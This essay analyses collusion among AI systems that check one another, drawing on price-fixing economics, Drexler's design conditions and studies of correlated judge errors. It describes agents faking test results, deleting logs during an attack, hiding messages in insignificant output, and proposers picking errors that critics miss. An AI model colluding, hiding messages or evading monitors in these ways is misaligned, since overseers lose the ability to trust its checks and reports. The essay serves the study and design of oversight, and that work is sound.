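# Collusion among AI systems: when it can be prevented and whether fixed-function services can take part

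## What collusion is and what it requires

Collusion among AI systems is cooperation between two or more of them that works against the people who rely on them. It matters for AI safety because many plans for using powerful systems have one system check another. For example, one model might write a program and a second read it for hidden faults, or one might answer a question and a critic (a system whose task is to find faults in another system's output) review the answer. People use these arrangements when the work is too long or too hard for them to check alone, so they would struggle to notice if the checking were a sham. If the critic and the system under review would both score better by letting faults pass, they may agree to deceive the user unless something prevents it.

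Eric Drexler, a researcher on AI safety, argued in 2019 that designers can prevent collusion among AI systems fairly easily, largely by controlling what the systems remember and what they pass to one another. His critics reply that capable systems would coordinate anyway. Judging between these views requires knowing what counts as collusion and what sustains it. Much of the theory on both points comes from economists who study price-fixing.

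### Which cooperation counts

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The Cooperative AI Foundation's summary of the paper, *New Report*, describes miscoordination as failure to cooperate despite shared goals, conflict as failure to cooperate because goals differ, and collusion as "undesirable cooperation".

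Defining collusion as undesirable cooperation leaves open who it is undesirable to. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the problem with an untrusted AI agent that tries to hack its operator's datacenter. A trusted monitor catches the attempt and reports it to human auditors, who shut the agent down. The monitor and the auditors both got what they wanted by cooperating, but from the agent's perspective, they colluded against it. The episode has the same structure as one in which the monitor and the agent cooperate against the auditors.

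A usable definition of collusion has to name the people whose interests count. Collusion is cooperation among some agents that benefits them, or raises their task scores, against the interests or instructions of the people who rely on the arrangement. The definition includes task scores because nobody knows whether current AI systems have interests of their own, whereas the scores developers train them on are recorded. A team of agents that splits up a programming job for its user is only cooperating, but it is colluding if it quietly agrees to skip the tests and report that they passed.

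Many people would also require secrecy. One commenter on the LessWrong post defends the dictionary sense, in which collusion is a secret agreement. A reply cites the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by a large group of OpenAI's agents. Investigators found that the agents rarely seemed to care about evading human detection, yet people still called it collusion. Another commenter disputes this reading because the agents planned to delete logs of their activity. The harm from collusion does not depend on secrecy, although colluders usually have good reason to hide because a user who sees what they are doing will stop them.

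Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, drop secrecy for that reason, and drop intention too, so as not to assume that artificial systems have any. Their definition compares two joint policies, where a joint policy is a full description of how every agent behaves. Call the baseline π and the alternative π′, and write U for an agent's expected total reward. There must be at least two colluders and at least one victim, and nobody can be both. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if

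- U(π′) > U(π) for every colluder, and
- U(π′) < U(π) for every victim.

It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

The weak version is easy to apply wherever players' results are scored. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) applied it to a four-player bluffing game in which two language-model players could accept a private message channel. In the comparison they highlight, opening the channel raised the partners' reward per game from 10.33 to 31.80 and lowered the other two players' average from 3.89 to 3.06, which meets both conditions. They did not apply the strong version, because language models need not play equilibrium strategies and checking whether they do would require a separate analysis.

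Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, think the definition fits language models poorly because it requires a known utility for each agent, and it is unclear whether these models have coherent utilities. In the Hugging Face attack, an outside company was harmed, but no agent ended up worse off and none was obviously better off, apart from progress on the goal OpenAI had set. Rose, Cullen and colleagues also object that agents can change roles during a game, and that the definition leaves out communication, without which, in their view, agents are merely coordinating. Their own definition requires that the members of a group communicate, that this leads them to harmful actions, and that they would not have taken those actions without communicating. They count watching another agent's past moves as communication, so the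 agents need not exchange messages. In practice they settle for a correlation between communication and harm, since an observer often cannot rerun events without the communication.

That causal condition fills a gap in the weak definition, which doesn't require any connection between the colluders. Suppose two strangers at a poker table each take lessons and start winning. Both gain and the other players lose, so the inequalities hold, even though the two have never paid each other any attention.

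Shared mistakes among AI systems can look like collusion. Two reviewing models with similar training data may both miss the same bug, which harms the user as much as if they had agreed to ignore it. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, describes the equivalent problem for petrol stations. When the price of crude oil rises, every station's wholesale price rises too, so they all raise their prices at about the same time, as a cartel might. To distinguish collusion from a shared cause, an investigator has to ask what each party would have done if the other had acted differently. The investigator could replace one of the reviewing models with a reviewer that reports everything, tell the other model, and see whether its reports change. If the two models only shared a blind spot, the remaining model would still miss the bug.

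### Reward and punishment

Harrington, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, bases his account of collusion on that dependence of one party on another. A supracompetitive price is a price above the one that independent competition in a single round would produce. He argues that such prices are a result of collusion rather than collusion itself, since government regulation can also produce them, and a firm can charge too much on its own, though it loses its customers. Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that get rivals to charge too much by rewarding them for keeping the price up and punishing them for cutting it.

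American courts instead look for an agreement, in the sense of a "meeting of minds", and they almost always want evidence that the parties communicated. For human managers the two approaches roughly coincide, since a shared understanding to restrict competition can be an understanding about who will punish what. Harrington argues that the two approaches can give different results for software. Two managers may each buy a learning program to set prices, unaware that the other has done so, and the programs may arrive at a reward-and-punishment scheme in which one firm's price causes the other's without anyone intending or understanding it.

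*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion as an arrangement in which agents earn more, and a third party does worse, than in the single-round equilibrium, and which is sustained by the threat of punishment.

Punishment may not belong in the definition of collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) reports no evidence of credible threats among its pairs of already trained pricing policies, and suggests that realistic collusion may not rely on them. It seems safer to define collusion by who cooperates against whom, and to treat punishment as the best-understood way of sustaining it.

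### Explicit and tacit collusion

Collusion is explicit when the parties reach it by exchanging messages about what to do, and tacit when they do so without such messages, by reacting to or predicting one another's behaviour. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) makes much the same distinction for AI agents, classing direct messaging or central control as explicit and shared incentives or behavioural adaptation as tacit.

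Explicit and tacit collusion are harder to tell apart when ordinary business data can carry a message. In the American radio-spectrum auctions of the 1990s, Harrington recounts, bids on a licence ran into the millions of dollars, so the last three digits cost a bidder next to nothing. The company Omnipoint sometimes set those digits to the code number of a different market, to tell a rival which licences it wanted left alone. This is best classed as explicit collusion, because the digits served no other purpose. Similarly, AI systems can still send each other messages after a designer removes their chat channel if they can choose the insignificant parts of their output.

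Harrington holds that communication is neither necessary nor sufficient for collusion. Firms in a concentrated market can keep prices up without communicating, by watching each other, and two firms can promise to raise prices but only one may do it. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing teams of language-model agents, finds that evidence of collusion in what agents write can also differ from the evidence in what they do, so it distinguishes direct, hidden and attempted collusion. A transcript in which agents plan to collude is a bad sign, but it does not show that they carried out the plan.

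Communication makes collusion much easier, though. In *Regulating Collusion*, Chassang and Ortner (2022) find it "in a sense surprising" that firms do not manage tacit collusion more often, and they attribute this to the high cost of miscoordination. They also cite laboratory experiments with people in which communication channels helped greatly in establishing cooperation.

### Three requirements

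Put together, these accounts suggest that lasting collusion needs three things.

Collusion requires a joint gain, meaning an outcome that every member prefers to what it would get by working honestly. Such a gain is less certain for a critic and the system it reviews than for two firms. If a developer scores the critic on the faults it finds, the critic lowers its score by staying silent, and the system under review needs some way to make up for that loss.

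The members also need a way to reach the same plan. Moving first, alone, can be expensive. Harrington cites an internal Standard Oil analysis of three occasions when the company led a move to reduce gasoline discounts, in which its sales volume fell by more than 19% on average within a week. Messages reduce that risk, even when they go only one way. Chassang and Ortner describe a case, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1939, in which a cinema owner wrote to film distributors asking each of them to impose restrictions on competing cinemas. Every copy of the letter named all the recipients, so each distributor knew that the others had received the same request, and they went along with it. The Court thought the evidence supported a finding that the distributors had also agreed among themselves, but held that this was not necessary for an unlawful conspiracy, because they knew they were being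 invited to act jointly and took part.

Finally, something has to keep members from defecting. A defector is a member of a would-be colluding group who does not go along with the collusion. The joint gain is often what tempts a member to defect. For example, if all the other firms keep their prices high, a firm that cuts its price can take their customers.

### A pricing game

The following game has the structure of Harrington's example, with different numbers. Two firms sell the same product, and each chooses a high or a low price without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is firm A's profit and the second is firm B's.

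| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 10, 10 | 1, 18 |
| **A prices low** | 18, 1 | 4, 4 |

Suppose the firms play once. If B prices high, A earns 10 by pricing high and 18 by pricing low. If B prices low, A earns 1 by pricing high and 4 by pricing low. A does better by pricing low whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore price low and earn 4, although each would earn 10 if both priced high. Promising beforehand to price high doesn't change this, because each firm still earns more by breaking the promise.

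Now suppose the two firms play this game, called the stage game, repeatedly, with no known last round. Repetition alone does not raise prices. A high price is profitable only if later prices depend on what happened earlier. If B ignores earlier rounds when setting its price, A loses nothing in the future by undercutting today. If both firms ignore earlier rounds, low prices in every round remain the only equilibrium.

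The simplest way to arrange that is a rule economists call grim trigger. A firm prices high until either firm prices low, and then prices low in every later round.

To compare profits at different dates, we need a discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. With δ = 0.8, a profit of 10 is worth 8 now if it comes in the next round and 6.4 if it comes in the round after that.

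Suppose B follows grim trigger. If A keeps the price high, it gets 10 in every round:

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)

If A undercuts, it gets 18 once. From then on B prices low for ever, and A's best reply is to price low as well, for 4 a round:

18 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the price high is at least as good when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 18 − 18δ + 4δ, or 14δ ≥ 8. So the condition is

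δ ≥ (18 − 10)/(18 − 4) = 8/14 ≈ 0.57

The numerator is what a firm gains by cheating once, and the denominator is the gap between the cheating profit and the profit under punishment. At δ = 0.5, colluding is worth 20 and cheating is worth 22, so the cartel collapses. At δ = 0.8, colluding is worth 50 and cheating is worth 34, so the cartel holds. The threat of punishment is also believable, because once both firms are pricing low, neither gains by being the first to raise its price.

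The discount factor can represent either the firms' patience or the probability that there will be another round. On the second reading, a threshold of 0.57 corresponds to an average of only about two and a third rounds. But collusion fails if both firms know which round will be the last. They would undercut each other in that round, so they would have nothing to lose by undercutting in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

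Punishment does not have to last forever to deter cheating, but in this game one round is never enough, however patient the firms are, because cheating gains a firm 8 and each round of low prices costs it only 6. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least about 0.76. Collusion is harder to sustain when firms earn more by competing. If both firms earned 6 instead of 4 when pricing low, the punishment would be milder and the grim-trigger threshold would rise to 8/12, or about 0.67.

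The 0.57 figure is only a condition for collusion to be possible. Low prices in every round remain an equilibrium at any discount factor, so the firms still have to coordinate on high prices, and messages can help them do that. The figure also applies only to the plan in which both firms price high in every round. They could instead take turns undercutting each other, which pays each firm 9.5 a round on average. That is slightly less than 10, but the firm whose turn it is to price high gives up only 3 today (it gets 1 when it could have had 4) and collects 18 in the next round. If the punishment for deviating is low prices for ever, this plan holds for any δ of at least 3/14, or about 0.21.

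The pricing argument also applies to AI systems that check each other, provided their rewards rank in the same order. Ignoring another system's faults corresponds to pricing high, and reporting them corresponds to undercutting. Unlike an antitrust authority, a developer can choose the rewards.

### Where a system can adapt

Grim trigger works only if a low price in one round can change what the other firm does in a later round. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists "the ability to adapt over time" as a feature that agents in multi-agent AI systems may have. For an AI system, that phrase covers at least four different things, which a designer can switch on and off separately.

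During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise its score. When two systems interact during training, each can adjust to what the other does. Economists usually simulate this setting.

Retraining between deployments has the same effect, but more slowly. An operator collects records of the systems at work and uses them to train the next version. The weights are fixed during each job, but if a system's reports about its partner affect the partner's next round of training, or its own, then what the systems do in one job still affects later jobs.

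A system with stored memory writes notes to a file, a database or a message board and reads them when it starts another task, without any change to its weights. A one-line note that a partner defected is enough for the system to follow a grim trigger strategy.

There is also the current context, the text a language model receives as input during a task, including everything it and others have written so far. Rose and colleagues model an agent as a function of frozen weights and a history of context that grows with every step. The function stays the same, but its output changes because its input does. The context disappears when the task ends unless someone saves it, but one long task can include hundreds of exchanges, which is enough rounds for agents to collude.

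An adaptive agent is a system whose behaviour changes with experience, through learning, stored memory or a growing context. A fixed function is a system whose mapping from input to output does not change between uses. A frozen policy is a trained decision rule that no longer learns but may still react to past events shown in its input. A history-blind system receives no information about earlier rounds, whether through memory, learning or the input. A fixed function is not necessarily history-blind. In the pricing game, for example, grim trigger is a fixed rule that takes a record of past prices and returns a price. Even if an operator permanently freezes a model's weights and wipes its notes after every task, the model can still follow this rule exactly if its prompt includes the earlier rounds.

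## Drexler's argument that collusion can be designed out

Section 20 of Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, claims that collusion among superintelligent oracles "can readily be avoided". An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. In a 2025 essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

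Section 20 answers an objection to using very capable AI for safety research. People could ask an oracle that knows far more than they do how to make AI safe. But if training had accidentally given it a goal of its own, it might answer falsely in pursuit of that goal, and they might not notice. They could ask other oracles to check the answer, but the objection is that these would be no more trustworthy than the first and would help it deceive. Drexler replies that designers can arrange a group of untrustworthy oracles so that this cooperation fails, and that the group's answers can then deserve more trust than any member's. He assumes that the oracles are superhumanly competent, but most of the argument depends on a second assumption, that developers can control what information reaches each oracle in training and in use.

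The 2025 essay describes how such a group might run a large project. Competing models draft plans and criticise each other's drafts. People choose a plan, with advice from other competing systems that look for problems. Specialised agents carry out the steps, and separate systems monitor budgets and milestones and report to people.

### The six conditions

The Future of Humanity Institute report lists five circumstances that help collusion, each with an opposite that hinders it. Drexler later posted a revised version online that adds a sixth, on communication, and the 2025 essay reprints it. He argues that developers have ordinary reasons to choose the option in each pair that hinders collusion, so they would give up little by preventing it.

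| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Design choice that supplies the hindrance |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Have several different systems propose answers |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | A single defector spoils it | Use varied critics, any one of which might expose a deception |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Give proposers and critics competing tasks |
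| Any two actors can communicate | Few and limited channels | Connect only the components that need each other's output |
| Repeated decisions, visible actions | Single decisions, mostly hidden actions | Apply fixed models to one problem after another |
| Common knowledge of all this | No such knowledge | Give each system only the information its task requires |

A pricing example shows why collusion is harder to sustain among more participants. Suppose n firms split a profit of 1 equally in each round while they all keep prices high. A firm that undercuts the rest takes the whole profit for one round, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If δ is the value of next round's profit relative to this round's, colluding is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 1. The cartel therefore holds only if δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. The calculation applies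 to AI critics only where a defector gains what the others give up, for instance if the developer gives the whole reward to the first critic that reports a fault. Drexler expects developers to use many systems anyway, because several different proposals tend to contain a better answer than one.

Adding actors can also make collusion easier. A coup needs a critical mass of officials, and a larger inner circle gives the plotters more people to recruit. Having more actors protects the user only if collusion has to be nearly complete to work, which is Drexler's second condition. He would meet this condition with critics that can each disrupt a deception alone. But this rule also produces false alarms. If ten independent critics each wrongly object to 5% of honest answers, about 40% of honest answers will draw at least one objection. Somebody then has to decide which objections are sound, so the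 rule works best when a critic can point to a fault that people can verify.

Collusion is less likely between AI systems that have opposed objectives or different training histories. Developers can create opposed objectives by scoring proposers on their answers and critics on the faults they find. The two then have less to gain from a deal, because what raises a critic's score lowers the proposer's. Systems with different training histories find it harder to predict each other and are less likely to overlook the same things. Different histories are harder to arrange, and copies of a single model share the same history.

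The communication condition concerns how many channels exist and how much each can carry. With one proposer and ten critics, there are 55 channels if every component can message every other. If each critic only reads the proposer's answer and reports to a person, there are ten channels between components, all from the proposer. Drexler expects engineers to prefer the sparse design anyway, to avoid unwanted dependencies. But the answer still reaches all ten critics, and in experiments, language models have passed hidden information through text that another system was monitoring.

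Drexler would use fixed copies of a model that keep no memory from one problem to the next. Each decision would then be a single move made without knowledge of earlier ones, removing the repetition that reward and punishment depend on. He expects developers to do this because fixed models give stable results.

The last condition is about common knowledge, which means that everybody knows something, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. The cinema owner's letter created common knowledge by listing every recipient. A critic that does not know how many other critics exist, or what they were trained to do, has to guess whether silence is safe. Drexler thinks developers will naturally give different systems different information and leave out information about the general circumstances.

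Today's language models meet this condition poorly. Developers train them on a large share of public text, so models from different companies have much the same background knowledge, very likely including published oversight schemes. Developers can still withhold details of a particular deployment, such as which models act as critics and whether a given answer is part of a test.

In a footnote to the Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler considers a worse case, in which superintelligent systems infer from very little evidence that others like them exist and decide to collude. He answers that systems this capable would also infer that they face specialised critics and adversarial judges unlike themselves, and would see that deception is too risky. This answer works only if the systems expect some critics to defect from the collusion, because a system that expected every critic to stay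 silent would have no reason to fear them.

### What a there-exists argument proves

Drexler calls his case a "there-exists argument against a for-all proposition". The proposition is that superintelligent systems will collude however people arrange them, so he needs only one arrangement in which they do not. Showing that some other arrangement fails does not refute his argument. If a critic points out that two copies of a model with a shared chat channel would collude, Drexler can agree and recommend different models without the channel.

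Drexler is right that people who reject every scheme with more than one AI system because "the AIs would collude" are making a universal claim and need to argue for it. But his own claim, that some arrangements would prevent collusion, also needs support, most directly from an example. He lists conditions that *tend* to disrupt collusion and gives reasons to think developers can meet them, but he doesn't specify an arrangement and show that it works. His conclusion that preventing collusion "seems both possible and practical" is therefore a judgement of plausibility.

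The claim that some group of AI systems would not collude is too weak to be of much use. A group of pocket calculators will never collude, and neither will a group of superintelligent systems that happen to be hostile to each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known critic of Drexler's argument, grants that some non-colluding set of superintelligences is possible. The important question is whether developers can recognise and build an arrangement that resists collusion and does work that people could not do themselves.

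The version of Drexler's thesis that is useful to a builder says that some arrangement of AI systems would make collusion fail whatever strategy its components found. Because this claim covers every strategy, a single way for the components to collude is a valid objection to the arrangement a builder has chosen. The builder can change the design to block that strategy, but then has to consider the next one.

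A builder would also want to know how much each condition contributes. The list does not specify whether meeting five conditions can make up for badly violating a sixth, or how different two models have to be to count as diverse. Anyone choosing between research programmes also needs probabilities, since an approach that could work may still be unlikely to. Drexler responds that such arrangements complement efforts to make individual systems trustworthy, so nobody has to choose between them. That seems fair, though a developer who relied on such an arrangement to justify using less trustworthy systems would be making that choice.

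### Christiano on hidden assumptions

Drexler cites in support *On heterogeneous objectives*, a 2015 post by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano wrote that "the implicit argument for the robustness of collusion makes a lot of implicit assumptions", and that he could not assess them until somebody made the argument explicit. Seven years later, Drexler wrote that he still had not seen an explicit version.

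The post takes collusion more seriously than that remark suggests. Christiano imagines two agents that can each steal a cookie every day. A successful theft gives the thief 1. If the other agent interferes, it gets 1 and the thief gets −2. Each agent gains by stopping the other, which would seem to prevent theft, but both steal if they can commit to leaving each other alone. If the designer rules out commitments, repeated interaction can sustain the same deal. An agent that interferes while its own theft succeeds gets 2 that day, but nothing afterwards if all cooperation then ends. Honouring the deal gives it 1 a day, so the deal holds at any discount factor of at least 0.5. Christiano then rules out repetition and communication, and each time he finds another possible route to collusion. He compares the result to a system that badly wants a cookie but can't jump high enough to reach it.

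His reason for optimism is that common training methods may not produce systems that want the cookie in this sense. Consider a critic trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model by small steps that each reduce its error. In round t the critic fₜ receives an input Bₜ, such as an answer to review, and incurs a loss ℓ that is lower when it does its task better. For well-behaved (convex) problems, the total loss over T rounds satisfies

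Σ ℓ(fₜ(Bₜ), Bₜ) ≤ Σ ℓ(f′(Bₜ), Bₜ) + R(T)

for any fixed alternative critic f′, where R(T) grows more slowly than T. In other words, the trained critic does almost as well per round as the best fixed critic would have done on the same inputs.

Suppose the critic stays silent about faults because silence leads to easier inputs later. The formula does not reward this, because it compares the critic with an alternative that reports the faults and receives exactly the same inputs, including the easy ones. The alternative has the lower loss, so training pushes the critic towards reporting.

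This argument is more specific than Drexler's list, and Christiano says it is the kind of analysis he would want to rely on, though he also endorses several of Drexler's design choices. It has limits, some of which he states. The guarantee assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, and he accepts that training might produce a system that colludes in pursuit of its own goals. The loss also has to penalise the critic for staying silent about a fault, so the developer must know the fault was there. Planting faults solves this during training, but the critic might learn to recognise them. Finally, the argument covers only systems trained to choose well one action at a time. Developers now also train agents on long tasks and reward the final outcome, which gives early actions credit for their later effects.

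Christiano explicitly excludes agents with conflicting long-term goals. He writes that anyone who combines several such agents should expect them to pursue some mixture of their goals. His remark about unstated assumptions therefore supports Drexler's oracles and critics much better than a team of autonomous agents.

### Large ensembles and two-player debate

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) agrees with Drexler that collusion can be made very unlikely, but thinks this takes careful design and a large ensemble. For an unconstrained game between two players, he sides with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the systems become more capable. His example is safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

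Debate does badly on several of Drexler's conditions. There are only two players, often copies of the same model, and they read and answer each other over several turns. In its favour, one debater's win is the other's loss, and a single honest debater can expose the other. Davidad's view implies that these advantages would not be enough for very capable systems. He offers this view as an opinion, without deriving it, but it closely follows the structure of the six conditions. It also implies that evidence about one multi-agent scheme may be of little use in judging another.

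Davidad also favours limiting what a successful conspiracy could achieve. Some search algorithms use guesses to run faster, while an ordinary program guarantees that any result they return is correct. If AI systems supply only the guesses, collusion between them can slow the search but cannot get a false result accepted. This only works for problems whose answers a program can verify, which excludes many of the questions people would most like to ask an oracle.

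### Ten critics

Drexler's case for large ensembles of critics depends on how differently the critics behave. Suppose a proposer gives a deceptive answer, each of ten critics has a 20% chance of exposing it, and one exposure is enough to stop the answer.

If the critics are independent, the deception survives only when all ten miss it:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

If the ten critics behave identically, either all of them expose it or none does, so nine of them add nothing and it survives with probability 0.8.

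Real critics will fall somewhere in between. Suppose that half of all deceptions are invisible to every critic, and that each critic independently exposes each of the others with probability 0.4. A critic still catches 20% of deceptions on average. But the survival probability is now

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

No number of extra critics can bring it below 0.5. The correlation between any two critics' results in this example is only 0.25, which many people would call weak. (It is the variance in the chance of detection, 0.04, divided by 0.2 × 0.8.)

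The number of objections needed to reject an answer also matters. If six of ten independent critics had to object, the deceptive answer would be accepted more than 99% of the time. A single critic whose objection was enough to reject the answer would protect the user better.

As with the two reviewers that miss the same bug, none of this requires the critics to collude.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

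Several research groups have measured how often models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions and screened résumés. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

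The same work contains a simulation similar to the ten-critic example. Each of 20 firms uses a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. If the rankings were random and independent, an applicant would have a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of getting no interviews. With real models, the chance was about 20%. Part of that difference is legitimate, since every competent ranking should place an unsuitable applicant low.

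In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable. They measured how much errors overlapped beyond what accuracy alone would produce. Models acting as judges were also more generous to models that resembled them. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. A critic that resembles the proposer may therefore be lenient even if the two haven't colluded.

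Later measurements express the problem as an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independence would predict fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, and going beyond five judges added very little. A study of product labelling, *SynthAVE* (2026), arrived at a similar figure, with 21 judge configurations worth about 2.6. There the correlation was 0.53 between judges of one family and 0.34 across families, so using different families helped somewhat.

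Errors may be more correlated among the most recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had AI models judge which of two responses was better. Ten judges, built from five small open-weight models with two prompt styles each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each of these three was right more than 90% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

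The figure for forecasting is even higher but harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But when something surprising happens, every reasonable forecaster errs in the same direction, so shared blind spots cannot explain all of the correlation.

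These results are evidence against assuming that critics from different companies are independent, but diversity can still help. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open-weight ones. Adding five small judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three best models alone (91.5% against 93.3%), because the small judges made more mistakes. But when a single verifiable objection is enough, a weaker critic with different blind spots may be more useful than another strong one with the same ones.

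*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Drexler's critics. Models searched 30 pieces of code and writing for 150 planted errors. Of the errors found by at least one of two reviews, both reviews found 52% when they came from the same model and 37–46% when they came from different models. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work caught 42.7% of the planted errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a strong model from another company raised this to 56.7%. That combination did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Song could not verify some of the same-model records. Still, the 52% overlap suggests that even two runs of one model differ considerably in their honest mistakes, so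 the 0.8 in the ten-critic example is probably too pessimistic for mistakes of that kind.

All of these experiments used ordinary questions or errors that nobody had chosen to evade those judges. A deceptive proposer could choose which errors to make. In the example where half of all deceptions are invisible to the critics, a proposer that knew which half would use only those, and the critics would miss all of them. It would need to know a lot about the critics to do this, so withholding their identities and past results from the proposer is useful even if the critics are honest.

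## Whether fixed functions can collude

Drexler's condition about repeated decisions is the most ambitious of his six, because it would remove a means that colluders normally depend on. He wrote in 2019 that developers will naturally apply "fixed (hence memory-free) system instantiations" to one problem after another, and that this yields "history-blind, single-move decisions".

A function with no access to past interactions cannot bargain, because it never receives the reply to an offer. It also has no record of its partners' past behavior, so it cannot build trust with them, punish those that defect, or learn their habits.

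Drexler's usual example is machine translation, in which a system takes one string of text and returns another. To do this well, the system may need to know a lot about politics, chemistry or sport, but its task ends once it has translated the text it was given. Suppose a second system compares each translation with the original and reports errors. If the checker ignores a mistranslated clause on Monday, the translator has no information about this on Tuesday, so it cannot reciprocate.

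A specialist AI system can be both extremely competent and fixed, because its learning can happen before anyone uses it. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) proposes a way to build such systems by separating the ability to learn from what a system has learned. (MDL stands for minimum description length.) Developers would first have an AI system rewrite another one to be as small as possible while still able to learn, which should strip out most specific facts and plans. Drexler compares the result to an infant, who can learn any language but starts without a vocabulary. Developers would then teach each copy of this learner one specialism, such as proving theorems or designing aircraft. Finally, they could compress each specialist again to remove its ability to learn, or restart it from the same saved state before every task.

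Drexler also allows a "more relaxed policy" under which specialists build on earlier results stored in a standard form, such as a list of proved theorems. A standard form leaves less room for hidden messages than free text does, but a system that reads earlier results is no longer completely history-blind.

### Why history-blind players compete

We can prove the central part of Drexler's claim with the pricing game. In that game, each firm earns 10 if both price high and 4 if both price low. If one firm undercuts the other, it earns 18 and the other earns 1.

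Suppose neither firm's plan depends on what has happened. Firm A will charge a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and firm B will charge b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. (They may also draw each price at random, using odds set in advance.) If u is A's profit in a single round, its total profit is

u(a₁, b₁) + δu(a₂, b₂) + δ²u(a₃, b₃) + …

Suppose that in some round, say the fifth, a₅ is not A's best reply to b₅. If A switches to its best reply in that round and changes nothing else, B's later prices stay the same, because B's plan doesn't depend on what A did. A's profit rises in round five and stays the same in every other round, so its total profit rises. The original two plans were therefore not an equilibrium.

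In any equilibrium between history-blind players, every round must therefore be an equilibrium of the stage game, which here means low prices. This is true however patient the players are. At a discount factor of 0.99, firms that remember past rounds can easily sustain high prices, but history-blind firms still undercut each other in every round.

This result protects the people relying on the systems only if the equilibrium of a single round is good for them, and in some games it is not. Suppose two critics review an answer that contains a fault, and the developer treats a lone objection as a false alarm. Each critic scores 5 if both object, 1 if it stays silent and −2 if it objects alone. Both objecting is an equilibrium, but so is both staying silent, because a critic that objected alone would score −2 instead of 1. Two history-blind critics could therefore stay silent in every round,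 even with no threat of punishment for objecting. The developer could prevent this by rewarding each critic for any fault it reports that a person can verify, whatever the other critic does.

The proof also describes which plans are stable, but a fixed function does not choose its plan. A program that always returns "high" is history-blind, and two such programs will keep prices high for as long as they run. Either firm would earn more by replacing its program, but someone has to notice this and make the change. For AI systems, training usually takes the place of that decision, so the result depends on whether training pushes each system towards its own best reply. The proof assumes that neither program can read the other's code. A program that could do so would be able to price high only against programs that do the same.

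### A frozen table that punishes

Drexler no longer calls fixed systems memory-free in the revised version of his argument, which *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints. He writes instead that applying fixed models to a series of problems yields "in effect" a series of history-blind decisions. The new wording is better, because a fixed system with no memory of its own can still use information about the past if its input contains it.

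The following table turns grim trigger into a fixed function with four entries. Both firms use it, and both start by pricing high.

| A's last price | B's last price | Next price |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | high |
| high | low | low |
| low | high | low |
| low | low | low |

The table never changes and stores no information about the other firm. A firm using it still punishes undercutting forever, because each round's low prices are the input to the next round. The table therefore sustains high prices at any discount factor of at least 0.57.

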